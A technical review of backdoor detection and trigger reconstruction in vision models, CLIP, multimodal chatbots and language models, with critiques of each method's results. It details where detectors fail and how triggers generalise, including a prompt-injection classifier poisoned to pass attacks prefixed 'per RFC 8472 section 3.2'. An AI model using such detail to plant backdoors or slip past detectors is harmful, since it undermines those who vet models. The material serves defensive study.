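STRIP missed the triggers in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), where images had very similar entropies with and without the trigger, but that test used only 20 images. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested STRIP and SCALE-UP more broadly, on backdoored versions of CLIP, using ImageNet photographs, two triggers each planted in two ways, and three target labels. Depending on the target label, SCALE-UP's average AUROC was between 0.715 and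 0.743, while STRIP's was between 0.421 and 0.459, which is worse than guessing.

On a CLIP model trained from scratch on poisoned data, STRIP's AUROC was 0.061 for a patch and 0.005 for a blended picture, so it almost always rated a triggered image as less suspicious than a clean one. Overlaying a second picture may destroy a faint blended trigger, but that alone would not explain an AUROC this low, because triggered images would then look like clean ones and the AUROC would be near 0.5. Reversing the score would not work in general, because on food photographs STRIP's AUROC was 0.893 for the patch and 0.244 for the blended picture.

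### One small region decides the label

STRIP and SCALE-UP alter the whole image. TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), instead removes one region at a time. It assumes that a small region away from the main object is probably a trigger if removing it changes the label.

TRIM uses the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, to divide the image into regions. It skips any region that covers more than 25% of the image, since that is likely to be the main object or the background. It then fills in each remaining region with plausible content (inpainting), runs the suspect model on the result, and marks the region if the label changes. Finally, it fills in all marked regions of the original image together and uses the model's label for the repaired image.

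In one example, a model classified a photograph of a cassette player as a tench, a kind of fish, because of a yellow square in the photograph. Removing a mouse, a sheet of paper or the base of a monitor did not change the answer, but removing the yellow square restored "cassette player".

TRIM needs only predicted labels from the suspect model, but the defender has to run the segmentation and inpainting models. The table gives the percentage of triggered images on which the attack succeeded. A dash means there was no test.

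| Trigger | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, TRIM | ImageNet-10, no defence | ImageNet-10, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 97.17 | 3.30 | 96.03 | 5.98 |
| Blended pattern | 100.00 | 6.13 | 99.97 | 6.12 |
| Simulated physical patch | 99.99 | 4.70 | 88.64 | 5.18 |
| Trigger planted with correct labels | 99.01 | 1.16 | 97.16 | 2.10 |
| Dynamic (varying appearance or place) | 93.53 | 3.56 | 10.46 | 5.90 |
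| Two separate triggers | 91.56 | 3.45 | – | – |
| Trigger distributed over several places | 88.21 | 2.03 | – | – |
| Input-aware pattern | 98.12 | 16.34 | – | – |
| Object that fits the scene (VSSC) | – | – | 91.61 | 5.13 |

The input-aware pattern, which differs from image to image, was the hardest. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that such patterns are harder to isolate as regions and rarely match triggers that TRIM has already found. The dynamic trigger on ImageNet-10 is not a useful test, since it succeeded only 10.46% of the time without any defence, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

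The paper reports good results on blended patterns, but it gives the trigger size in this comparison as 3 by 3 pixels. The "blended" trigger may therefore be a small semi-transparent patch, not the full-image overlay that other studies use. Good results on a full overlay would be surprising, because it has no small region to remove. None of the tests includes a warp, which also affects the whole image.

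The test can fail when two triggers are each strong enough to produce the target label alone. Removing either one leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM marks neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a dominant trigger hides a weaker one. The low figure for two triggers in the table shows that the pair they tested did not usually behave this way.

TRIM also stores a feature vector for each region it examines and reuses the earlier verdict when a new region is similar enough. After 1,000 images, only 10% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10 still needed inpainting. This saves time, but if TRIM mistakes a harmless region for a trigger, it can repeat the false alarm on similar regions. On ImageNet-10, lowering the required similarity from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced accuracy on clean images from 73.1% to 24.9%, probably because TRIM reused wrong verdicts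 for many more regions.

### The picture makes the text irrelevant

With models that combine images and text, the defender can also test a suspect picture by keeping it fixed and changing the text. An ordinary picture should match some texts much better than others, whereas a picture with a trigger may produce the same result whatever the text.

BDetCLIP, the method of Niu and colleagues, applies this to a CLIP model that may itself contain a backdoor. For each class, such as "goldfish", GPT-4 writes several accurate descriptions of its colour, shape and behaviour. It also writes a random sentence, which the defender adds to "A photo of a goldfish", for example "The bright sun cast shadows on the bustling city street." The score is

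Ω(x) = Σ_y [cos(I, B_y) − cos(I, R_y)]

where I is the image's embedding, B_y is the average embedding of the accurate descriptions of class y, and R_y is the embedding of the phrase with the random sentence. The sum covers all classes because the defender does not know the correct one. If the difference averages 0.03 over 1,000 classes, Ω is 30. If it averages 0.01, Ω is 10. BDetCLIP flags images with a low score.

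With all embeddings scaled to length 1, Ω(x) equals I · D, where D is the sum of the differences B_y − R_y and is the same for every image. BDetCLIP therefore divides images along a single direction, as the 2024 detector of Stein and colleagues does. Unlike that detector, it derives the direction from GPT-4's sentences instead of labelled triggers, and it takes the embeddings from the suspect model. BDetCLIP assumes that the backdoor moves images to the low end of this direction.

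That assumption held for several triggers. On ImageNet, BDetCLIP's average AUROC was between 0.946 and 0.975 for the three target labels. TeCo, the best of the three other methods, scored between 0.881 and 0.945. It checks how predictions respond to blur, fog and other corruptions. On ISSBA, an input-dependent attack, BDetCLIP scored 0.927 and the others between 0.351 and 0.515. BDetCLIP checked 50,000 images in about three minutes, while STRIP took more than four hours.

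BDetCLIP did much worse against BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, where its AUROC was 0.694. STRIP usually fails on CLIP but did better here, with an AUROC of 0.794. BDetCLIP's AUROC rose to 0.909 after CleanCLIP, a separate repair procedure, but the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time.

The defender needs the model's image and text embeddings, which a service that returns only labels does not provide. They must also choose the length of the random sentences. In one test on the blended trigger, the AUROC was 0.887 with at most 10 words, 0.777 with at most 20, and 0.644 with at most 30. A defender without poisoned images cannot run this comparison to choose a length. The same problem applies to TRIM's 25% limit, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose because attack success was lowest around that value. Both methods work without trigger examples once the settings are fixed, but their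 developers tested those settings with such examples.

*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar test, Trap on Text, for chatbots that answer questions about pictures. In the paper's scenario, a company fine-tunes models on customers' data, and an attacker submits pictures that contain a trigger, each paired with a fixed reply such as "I can't answer this question." When the researchers planted such a backdoor, the model's attention shifted from the question to the image whenever the trigger was present.

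Trap on Text replaces every token of the question with a random one and asks again about the same picture. It first checks whether the two answers share a phrase of at least a certain length. If they do, it compares the model's confidence:

CDG = |H(a) − H(ã)|

where H is the average entropy per token, a is the original answer and ã is the answer to the scrambled question. A clean model should become much less certain, perhaps going from 0.3 to 2.8, a gap of 2.5. With a trigger, the entropy might only change from 0.3 to 0.4. The test flags the input if the gap is below a threshold. It does not need the model's weights, but it does need the probabilities behind each token of the answer.

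Rong and colleagues tested two models on two sets of questions, with a BadNets patch and a blended trigger. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time. Trap on Text reduced the success rate to at most 0.30%, and accuracy on clean questions changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points. When they poisoned 1% of the training data instead of 10%, up to 4.77% of attacks still succeeded despite the defence.

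The two checks are supposed to catch different backdoors, but the procedure flags an input only if it fails both. This can reduce false alarms, but the procedure will miss any trigger that passes either check. A backdoor that gives a different wrong answer to each question might pass the first check, because scrambling the question would produce a new answer. Rong and colleagues did not test such a backdoor. They did test an attacker who varied the wording of the refusal, and 3.8% to 4.5% of those attacks succeeded.

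Another test of Trap on Text used a trigger that combined a visual pattern with an unrelated word in the question. Scrambling the question removes the word, so this should be a hard case. Trap on Text reduced the attack's success from 32.0% to 4.5% for the patch and from 21.8% to 0.7% for the blended trigger. But the attack was weak even without the defense, and it may have succeeded only where the visual pattern alone was enough. A combined trigger that reliably needed both parts would be a more demanding test.

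### A backdoored model accepts another backdoor more easily

A defender can also test a language model without any suspect input. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, assume that a model that already has a backdoor learns a new one more easily. The defender invents a trigger and a response, and measures how well the suspect model and a clean model predict that response. BackFlush reports a backdoor if

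L_clean − L_suspect > τ

where L is each model's average loss on the invented examples and τ is a threshold. For example, a loss of 4.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.8% for each correct token and a loss of 2.5 to 8.2%. The gap of 1.5 would then count as evidence of a backdoor if τ were 1. The test takes the same time however many words could be the real trigger, since it does not search for one.

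Rachapudi and colleagues planted nine backdoors in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, then trained this model and a clean copy on one additional trigger. The backdoored model started with a clearly lower loss, but the gap soon disappeared as both models learned. The initial gap was similar when the backdoored model had fewer backdoors, even just one.

This does not yet establish that existing backdoors make new ones easier to learn. The test measures the loss before the new training has had any effect, so it reflects what the suspect model has already learned, not how fast it learns. The nine backdoors and the new one also came from two halves of the same artificial dataset, so the suspect model may have had a lower loss simply because it had already been trained on similar triggers and responses. Useful controls would be a model trained on the same kinds of response without any triggers,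 and a backdoor with a quite different response, such as insecure code.

Rachapudi and colleagues support the detection test only with loss curves for one model, and they give no value for τ and no detection or false-alarm rates. Their experiments on larger models measure how well BackFlush removes backdoors, which is a separate procedure from detection. The test also needs a clean model for comparison, although they criticise earlier defences for relying on one.

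Harmless training could also lower the loss. Rachapudi and colleagues note that some watermarks, which owners use to identify their models, work just like backdoors, in that a secret phrase produces a set response. If the suspect model has such a watermark and the comparison model does not, the test might report a backdoor.

### What an alarm leaves undone

The table lists the assumption behind each method and the cases that break it, or that could break it but remain untested.

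| Assumed effect of the trigger | Method | What the defender needs | Failures and untested cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images form a separate group in a network's features | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Training data, labels and a network trained on them | Single-pixel triggers; physical triggers; poisoned images with features like those of the target class |
| The trigger outweighs the rest of the image | STRIP | Class probabilities and clean images to overlay | Physical triggers; blended triggers on CLIP |
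| The trigger outweighs the rest of the image | SCALE-UP | Predicted labels | Sample-specific patterns on CLIP (AUROC 0.515) |
| One small region decides the label | TRIM | Predicted labels, plus segmentation and inpainting models | Input-aware patterns, in part; untested on warps |
| The picture's match with text hardly depends on what the text describes | BDetCLIP | Image and text embeddings, and a few clean images | BadCLIP |
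| The answer stays the same when the question is scrambled | Trap on Text | Probabilities for each token of the answer | Untested on backdoors whose answer depends on the question |
| The model already gives an invented backdoor response a higher probability | BackFlush | The model's loss and a clean comparison model | Untested on responses of a different kind |

Most of these methods complete only the first of the three tasks in trigger discovery. STRIP marks an image as suspicious but does not indicate whether the cause is a sticker, a warp or faint noise. Activation clustering groups suspicious images, which a person can then compare, but does not identify the pattern they share. BackFlush does not produce an image. TRIM does the most, because it marks a region and can recognise a similar one later. But the region may include some background as well as the trigger, and TRIM does not determine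 the trigger's type or whether two different-looking regions come from the same attack.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger's pattern will find it hard to tell a new trigger from a false alarm, and false alarms are especially likely for rare but harmless inputs. Suppose a training set has 5,000 photographs of stop signs, and 50 of them show signs covered in snow. These 50 may form their own group in the network's features, as poisoned images would. If the defender deletes them, the class loses only 1% of its images and accuracy on an ordinary test set barely changes. But the model is then trained without any examples of snow-covered signs and may fail on them.

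Tests on individual inputs can also raise false alarms. The correct label for a speed limit sign depends on a small region containing the digits, and TRIM may treat that region as a trigger. In tests of TRIM on GTSRB, accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 89.1% for the model with the blended trigger, and from 97.0% to 87.8% for the one with the simulated physical patch. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not report which signs caused the errors, so the digits are only a possible explanation. A chatbot might answer any question about a very dark photograph by saying that it cannot make out the image, and Trap on Text could mistake this for a backdoor. The accuracy figures for Trap on Text would not reflect such a false alarm if the model's original answer was already wrong.

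Setting the threshold on clean examples does not solve this. Niu and colleagues suggest using the lowest score in a small set of clean images. With 99 such images, a new clean image of the same kind has a 1% chance of scoring lower than all of them. But if one harmless input in a thousand is of an unusual type, there is a 91% chance that the 99 images include none of that type. The test could then flag every such input and raise the overall false-alarm rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

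When poison is rare, most alarms may be false, and a person reviewing the flagged inputs may not be able to tell which ones are poisoned. A photograph with an invisible noise trigger looks like any other photograph. The reviewer would need to know what the trigger is to clear a harmless input with confidence.

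## Reconstructing an unknown trigger from a suspect model

A defender who has a suspect model can use trigger inversion to search for a single change that makes the model assign the same label to many different inputs. If the search succeeds, it produces a candidate trigger pattern and a target label, while an input test such as STRIP only flags suspicious inputs.

Trigger inversion needs a trained model, so a defender cannot use it to vet an untrusted dataset before training. The defender could train a trial model on the dataset and search that model for a trigger, but this requires a training run and only works if the trial model learns the backdoor.

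### Searching for a small patch

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the standard method. Making a clean model classify every picture as a stop sign requires changing a large part of each picture, but if the model has a backdoor for "stop sign", a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

The defender takes one label y at a time and searches for a mask β and a pattern t, which turn a clean image x into x' by the patch formula. The search minimises

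average of L(f(x'), y) over the clean images + λ ‖β‖₁

Here f is the model, L is the cross-entropy loss and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries. The left-hand term is small when the altered images get label y, and the right-hand term is small when the mask covers few pixels. Mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1, so the defender can improve the mask by gradient descent. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images get label y. Neural Cleanse uses the same mask for all colour channels, so a solid 4-by-4 square has a size of 16.

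The search produces one mask for each label. To decide whether any mask is abnormally small, the defender computes the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a mask of size s is

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

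For example, suppose a model has ten labels and their masks have sizes of 18, 74, 80, 85, 88, 92, 95, 101, 107 and 116. The median is 90. The distances from it are 72, 16, 10, 5, 2, 2, 5, 11, 17 and 26, and their median (the MAD) is 10.5, so the denominator is 15.6. The smallest mask has an index of 72 / 15.6 = 4.6, and the defender flags its label. If that mask had a size of 70 instead of 18, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the mask's index would be only 1.3 and the backdoor would go undetected.

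Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks, four with a white-square trigger planted as in BadNets and two from the Trojaning attack. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. In one backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 harmless ones. Checking that network took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours when the researchers ran the full search only on the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the others.

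The table compares the mask sizes of the true and reconstructed triggers.

| Network | Attack | True trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | BadNets | 16 | 12.00 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | BadNets | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | BadNets | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces (PubFig) | BadNets | 576 | 171.11 |
| Faces (VGG Face) | Trojan square | 3,481 | 311.24 |
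| Faces (VGG Face) | Trojan watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 |

The reconstructed BadNets triggers were in the right place and looked roughly like the originals, with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. The reconstructed Trojan triggers were elsewhere in the image and looked different from the originals. Yet every reconstruction worked on more than 97.5% of images and activated the same neurons as the original. Wang and colleagues say the differences arise because a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and because the penalty on mask size removes pixels that the backdoor does not need.

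A reconstruction can reveal the target label and a working trigger without revealing the trigger the attacker used. The search is also easier because it does not have to find that exact trigger. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, a backdoored model's output often changes little around inputs that carry the trigger, which makes these models vulnerable to gradient-based inversion.

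### Triggers without a small mask

Neural Cleanse assumes that one small, fixed pattern works on every image. A large, faint pattern may not be small by this measure. For example, a picture blended across a 32-by-32-pixel image with a mask value of 0.1 has a size of 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102. That is more than six times the size of a solid 4-by-4 square and larger than most of the ten masks in the example above.

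A warp gives each pixel a new value that depends on the image, so no fixed pattern t can reproduce the warp. Input-dependent triggers may have no shared pattern to find.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*, trained 60 backdoored models for each attack on each of three datasets to measure how much the trigger affects detection. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected 90.0% of the models with a small white square as the trigger, 73.3% with a large one, 58.3% with the more transparent of two blended triggers, and 20.0% with an input-aware pattern.

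These figures are reported as accuracy, but they must be recall. On the Tiny-ImageNet image dataset, the figure for input-aware patterns is 6.7%, with an AUROC of 0.63. An accuracy of 6.7% on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models would imply an AUROC of at most 0.13.

Neural Cleanse detected warp-triggered models more often than the formula would lead us to expect, finding 86.7% of them on CIFAR-10 but only 40.0% on GTSRB. A model backdoored with a warp may also respond to some small patch, which the search can find even though the attacker never used it.

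### Widening the search

The adaptive adversarial probe of Wang and colleagues computes a separate change for each clean image instead of assuming a shared pattern. Each change pushes the model away from the correct label without aiming for any particular wrong one. In a backdoored model, the wrong answers tend to concentrate on the target label. The probe begins with a faint change to the whole image, of at most 4/255 per pixel, then repeatedly halves the area and strengthens the change until the area is below 3% of the image. The early stages suit blended triggers, and the later ones suit patches.

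On CIFAR-10, the probe detected 98.3% of the models with each blended trigger and 90.0% of those with a warp, but only 36.7% of those with an input-aware pattern. On Tiny-ImageNet, it detected 48.3% of the models with a large square and 13.3% of those with an input-aware pattern. The researchers used a different anomaly threshold for each dataset (3.5, 6.5 and 10.0), so a defender with a new dataset would need a way to choose one. The probe produces many image-specific changes, so it reveals the target label but does not isolate a single trigger.

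Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the shared pattern but let the search choose the space that contains it:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − β) ⊙ φ(x) + β ⊙ t)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to the ordinary patch formula. With a suitable φ, a colour filter or a warp can become a fixed pattern in that representation. Two neural networks learn φ and its inverse while the search adjusts β and t.

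A transformation this flexible could change the label of most images even in a model without a backdoor. UNICORN therefore limits the mask to 10% of the new space and requires the altered image to look like the original. It also requires the trigger to act through a small part of the network's activations. To test this, it combines that part with the remaining activations from other images and checks that the model still gives the target label. Without this last requirement, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers on one network fell from 94.25% to 64.56%.

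For a warp on CIFAR-10, UNICORN's reconstructed trigger worked on 99.95% of images, compared with 61.90% for Neural Cleanse's. For BPP, which changes how an image stores its colours, the figures were 99.33% and 55.83%. UNICORN reconstructed a patch in the correct corner and colour, and for filters and warps it found changes to the whole image that resembled the originals. None of the eight attacks tested used an input-dependent pattern. These success rates come from backdoored models, so they do not show how often UNICORN would find an equally strong pattern in a clean one.

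### Faint patterns in CLIP

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays an outside provider to adapt CLIP by prompt tuning. The provider leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only a small network that computes a prompt prefix for each image, like MetaNet in the 2025 detector of Stein and colleagues. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in this network. In the BadCLIP attack on prompt tuning, the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. It barely moves the image embedding but makes the small network produce nearly the same prefix for every triggered image, which shifts the text embeddings in favour of the target class. Methods that examine the encoders find nothing wrong because the encoders are clean.

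CLIP-Inspector restricts the strength of the pattern instead of its area. For each candidate class c, it searches for a pattern δ that minimises

−average of [s_c(x + δ) − max over k ≠ c of s_k(x + δ)]

with every entry of δ between −4/255 and 4/255. Here s_k is the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt for class k, so the loss falls as class c pulls ahead of its strongest rival. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled, out-of-distribution images, meaning images that belong to none of the candidate classes. A class is suspicious if its pattern works on many separate test images and the search reaches a low loss:

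S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c)

Each z is how many standard deviations the class is from the average over all classes. CLIP-Inspector standardises the scores S in the same way and classifies the model as backdoored if the highest standardised score is at least 2.

Jindal and colleagues trained one clean model and four backdoored ones on each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, which looks for a trigger that changes few pixels. The baselines made five passes over the same 1,000 images, whereas the original Neural Cleanse ran on the training set until the search converged.

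The 47 correct answers are less impressive given that 40 of the 50 models had a backdoor, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have been right 40 times. CLIP-Inspector missed two backdoored models and raised one false alarm. With only ten clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be well above or below the observed 10%. The threshold of 2 also looks low for 50 classes. If a clean model's scores followed a normal distribution, the highest would exceed 2 about two times in three. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on a small set of clean and poisoned models, but the defender would then need examples of backdoors.

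CLIP-Inspector identified the correct target class in 37 of the 40 backdoored models. One of the other three, a model with a warp trigger, still counts as a success even though the alarm was for the wrong class. All three came from datasets with classes that are hard for CLIP to distinguish, such as types of aircraft.

The reconstructed pattern need not resemble the true trigger. When the trigger was a warp, CLIP-Inspector found the right target class on eight of ten datasets, even though it can only add a fixed pattern and so cannot reproduce a warp. The reported similarity scores, 0.93 for its patterns and 0.96 for the BadCLIP trigger, compare each altered image with the unaltered one, so they measure how faint a pattern is, not how closely it matches the attacker's. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that carried the reconstructed patterns reduced the success of the original triggers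 to below 10%, so the patterns do act on the same backdoor.

An attacker can try to prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Jindal and colleagues tested this by training on images that contained a noisy version of the trigger but kept their correct labels. The attack's success rate fell from 98.48% to 64.35%, and that of the reconstructed patterns fell by about 20%, but CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably.

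### Why words are harder to search

A text trigger consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ possible triggers of length k. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ triggers of length five, and testing them all at a million per second would take about ten billion years.

Gradient descent cannot easily find a text trigger, because a token cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The model turns each token into an embedding, which can be changed gradually, but a search over embeddings usually ends between those of real tokens, so the result cannot be read as a word. The defender of a chatbot also cannot test every possible target, as they could with ten or even a thousand class labels, because the attacker's target can be any text.

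AMDET, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, searches for an embedding and makes no attempt to recover the words. It examines text encoders like the one in CLIP, where a trigger such as "zzzz" can make every sentence produce the embedding of "cat". In backdoored encoders, the researchers found that the other tokens concentrate their attention on the trigger, so the representations of all tokens in the sentence become very similar. AMDET inserts an adjustable embedding v at the start of ordinary sentences and minimises

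L_assimilation + λ L_deviation + γ L_anchor

The first term falls as the tokens' representations become more alike, the second as v changes the meaning of the sentence, and the third as the suspect model's output moves away from that of a clean reference model. In an ablation, recall dropped to zero without the third term, so the method depends on having a clean reference.

The search can also succeed on a clean model. Wang and colleagues found an embedding in OpenAI's official CLIP that overrode the rest of the sentence. AMDET filters out such cases by examining how the loss changes around v. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl in backdoored models and an irregular shape in clean ones.

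On 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET averaged 91.87% precision, 88.89% recall, and an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 89.90%. Each check took about five and a half minutes. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 13% for both CLIP and LongCLIP (a version for longer texts) and zero for SigLIP (a related model).

AMDET recovers the trigger's effect, so a defender learns roughly what the backdoor makes the encoder represent, but not which word to search for in a dataset. On CLIP and LongCLIP, the average cosine similarity between the output with v and the output with the true trigger was 0.83 to 0.88, but on SigLIP it was only about 0.50. The tests covered only fixed text triggers that work in any sentence, so they don't show whether AMDET works on image triggers.

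### Extracting a trigger from a language model's memory

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, published in 2026, avoids searching all possible phrases by using training data the suspect model has memorized. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the scanner prompts the model to reproduce poisoned training examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by their effects on the model's output probabilities and attention. The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's target, and it only has to run the model, not retrain it.

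On six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. It may also miss a trigger if the attacker has trained the model to ignore near-copies of it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a different kind of backdoor, one triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not activate the backdoor because it lacks the obsessive tone. When the researchers ranked all 512 texts with their own score, this one came second, between two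 meaningless strings of numbers. The experiment tested only the extraction step, and on a trigger with no fixed wording for the scanner to find, but it suggests that a model may rarely reveal such a trigger unprompted.

### Which near-copies of a phrase still work

A defender does not need the exact phrase if similar ones also activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that they often do. For each attack in the study, the researchers chose words that differed from the original trigger, and these also produced harmful responses. The trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

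Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested the limits of this tolerance more systematically. He fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, to label prompts as benign or as injection attacks, which try to override a chatbot's instructions. The training set had 546 ordinary examples plus a varying number of poisoned ones, in which an attack followed the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and had the label "benign". (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) He then put 42 phrases in front of attack prompts and measured how often the model labeled the prompts benign. The table shows these percentages for selected kinds of phrase.

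| Phrase before the prompt | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20 | 43 | 98 | 100 |
| Another RFC reference with a section number | 16 | 26 | 92 | 96 |
| An RFC reference without a section number | 11 | 20 | 81 | 90 |
| Another standard with a section number | 8 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
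| A section number alone | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| A random rare phrase | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With 50 poisoned examples, almost any RFC reference triggered the backdoor, but phrases like "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" usually did not. The model had learned to respond to "RFC" and a number, not to citations in general. With 20 examples, the backdoor was weaker and narrower, and other RFC references were half as effective as the exact trigger.

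These results make the search easier because a defender needs to find only an RFC reference, not the whole phrase. But a phrase with the correct section number and no "RFC" does barely better than a random one, so a program that improves its guess one token at a time gets almost no guidance until it finds "RFC".

The decisive word is also hard to predict. When Lelle planted the same trigger in Llama 3.2 1B, the model responded to the word "per" instead. Phrases that began with a lower-case "per" activated the backdoor 90% of the time, and other phrases did so 5% of the time. A different trigger on the Qwen model, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", still worked after some changes of wording, but not when the capitalization changed. No other category of phrase activated that backdoor.

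Lelle also used near-copies to detect backdoors without any search. His detector tries a fixed list of phrases on a suspect model and checks whether any of them, or the list as a whole, makes the model classify too many attacks as benign. He tested it on 30 poisoned and four clean versions of the Qwen model. When he removed the exact trigger from the list but left in five other RFC references, the detector separated the poisoned models from the clean ones perfectly. When he removed all RFC references, the AUROC was 0.91 or 0.93, depending on the statistic, and the detector missed five or four of the 30 poisoned models at a threshold that flagged none of the clean ones. All the missed models were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable attack. The admin-token trigger was harder to detect because nothing on the list resembled it, and the statistic that looks for a single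 unusually effective phrase failed completely.

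## Adding a newly found trigger from a few examples

Once a defender has found a new trigger and collected examples of it, they can add it to the detector's library. For DBOM, Stein and colleagues suggest fine-tuning only the prompt repository and prefix adapter on a small set of images with the new trigger. They expect this to be fast and to require few resources, but they report no experiment on it, and they leave the discovery of entirely new triggers to future work.

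Without this update, a defender would retrain DBOM's small trainable parts on the enlarged library. Stein and colleagues compare the update with retraining the entire vision-language model, but DBOM's ordinary training leaves both of CLIP's encoders frozen. The original training took 20 passes through the data on one graphics card. GTSRB has 39,209 training images, or about 274,000 with six poisoned copies of each. At DBOM's reported speed of 10.69 milliseconds per image, 20 passes take about 16 hours, plus the extra time that learning requires. Fine-tuning on 50 images would take minutes, so the update would save perhaps a day or two of computing, which matters if new triggers appear often.

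### The steps of an update

If an attacker puts a small green triangle on photographs of traffic signs, and no trigger in the library looks like it, the defender has to gather suspicious images, separate those with the triangle from the rest, and confirm that they share a pattern. The defender then names the trigger, adds it to DBOM's list, trains the detector, and checks that the detector still recognises the old triggers.

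Averaging the images is a simple way to confirm that they share a fixed pattern. If a pixel's value varies by about 60 (on a scale from 0 to 255) from one photograph to the next, its average over 25 photographs varies by only 60/√25 = 12. A white patch 135 levels brighter than the usual background then stands out clearly. Fixed noise that changes each pixel by 4 levels is still hidden, and it would take about 900 images to make it twice as large as the remaining variation in a single pixel. Averaging doesn't work for a warp or an input-dependent pattern, because these change each image differently.

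A shared pattern may still be harmless, like the snow on the stop signs in the earlier example. The defender can test this by pasting the pattern onto clean images and checking whether it changes the predictions of a model trained on the suspect data.

Adding the new name increases the number of trigger–object pairs from 70 to 80 on CIFAR-10 and from 301 to 344 on GTSRB. Twenty photographs can cover at most 20 of the 43 new pairs on GTSRB, so DBOM would have to recognise the triangle on the other signs without an example. It is designed to do this, but it had thousands of training images for each of the original triggers.

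The proposal does not explain how DBOM would learn what the new name means. For a given image, the prefix adapter adds the same shift to every phrase, so "green triangle, yield" and "BadNets square, yield" differ only in the trigger's name. If the defender trains only the repository and the adapter, the new name keeps its initial embedding. CLIP has probably learned something about the words "green triangle" from captions, but a label such as "trigger 7" would carry little information about the trigger. The defender could instead learn a vector for the new name, as CSP does for all its triggers and objects.

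The repository may not help much either. If DBOM's formulas are correct as printed, it doesn't use the retrieved prompts to make its final choice. Training them would then affect the answer only indirectly, through the loss they share with the prefix, and the adapter would have to learn nearly everything about the new trigger.

The defender has to train on clean images and images with old triggers as well as the new examples. If every training image contains a green triangle, DBOM can reduce its loss by predicting a green triangle for every input.

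### Where the examples come from

The hardest step is the first one, getting examples of the new trigger. DBOM cannot flag a trigger as new, so the defender needs another source of examples, such as an alarm or trigger inversion.

An alarm finds few examples of a new trigger, and they are mixed with false alarms. Suppose 0.5% of the GTSRB training images, or 196, contain the green triangle. An alarm with 60% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 118 of them, along with about 390 clean images, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged images contain the trigger. The sample is also biased toward images that are easy for the alarm to detect. If the alarm misses faint or partly hidden triangles, a detector trained on its output may miss them too.

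A reconstructed pattern avoids these problems if it closely matches the real trigger. The defender can stamp it onto any number of clean images, split equally among all 43 signs, and every stamped image has a correct object label. However, the defender would first have to train a trial model on the suspect data.

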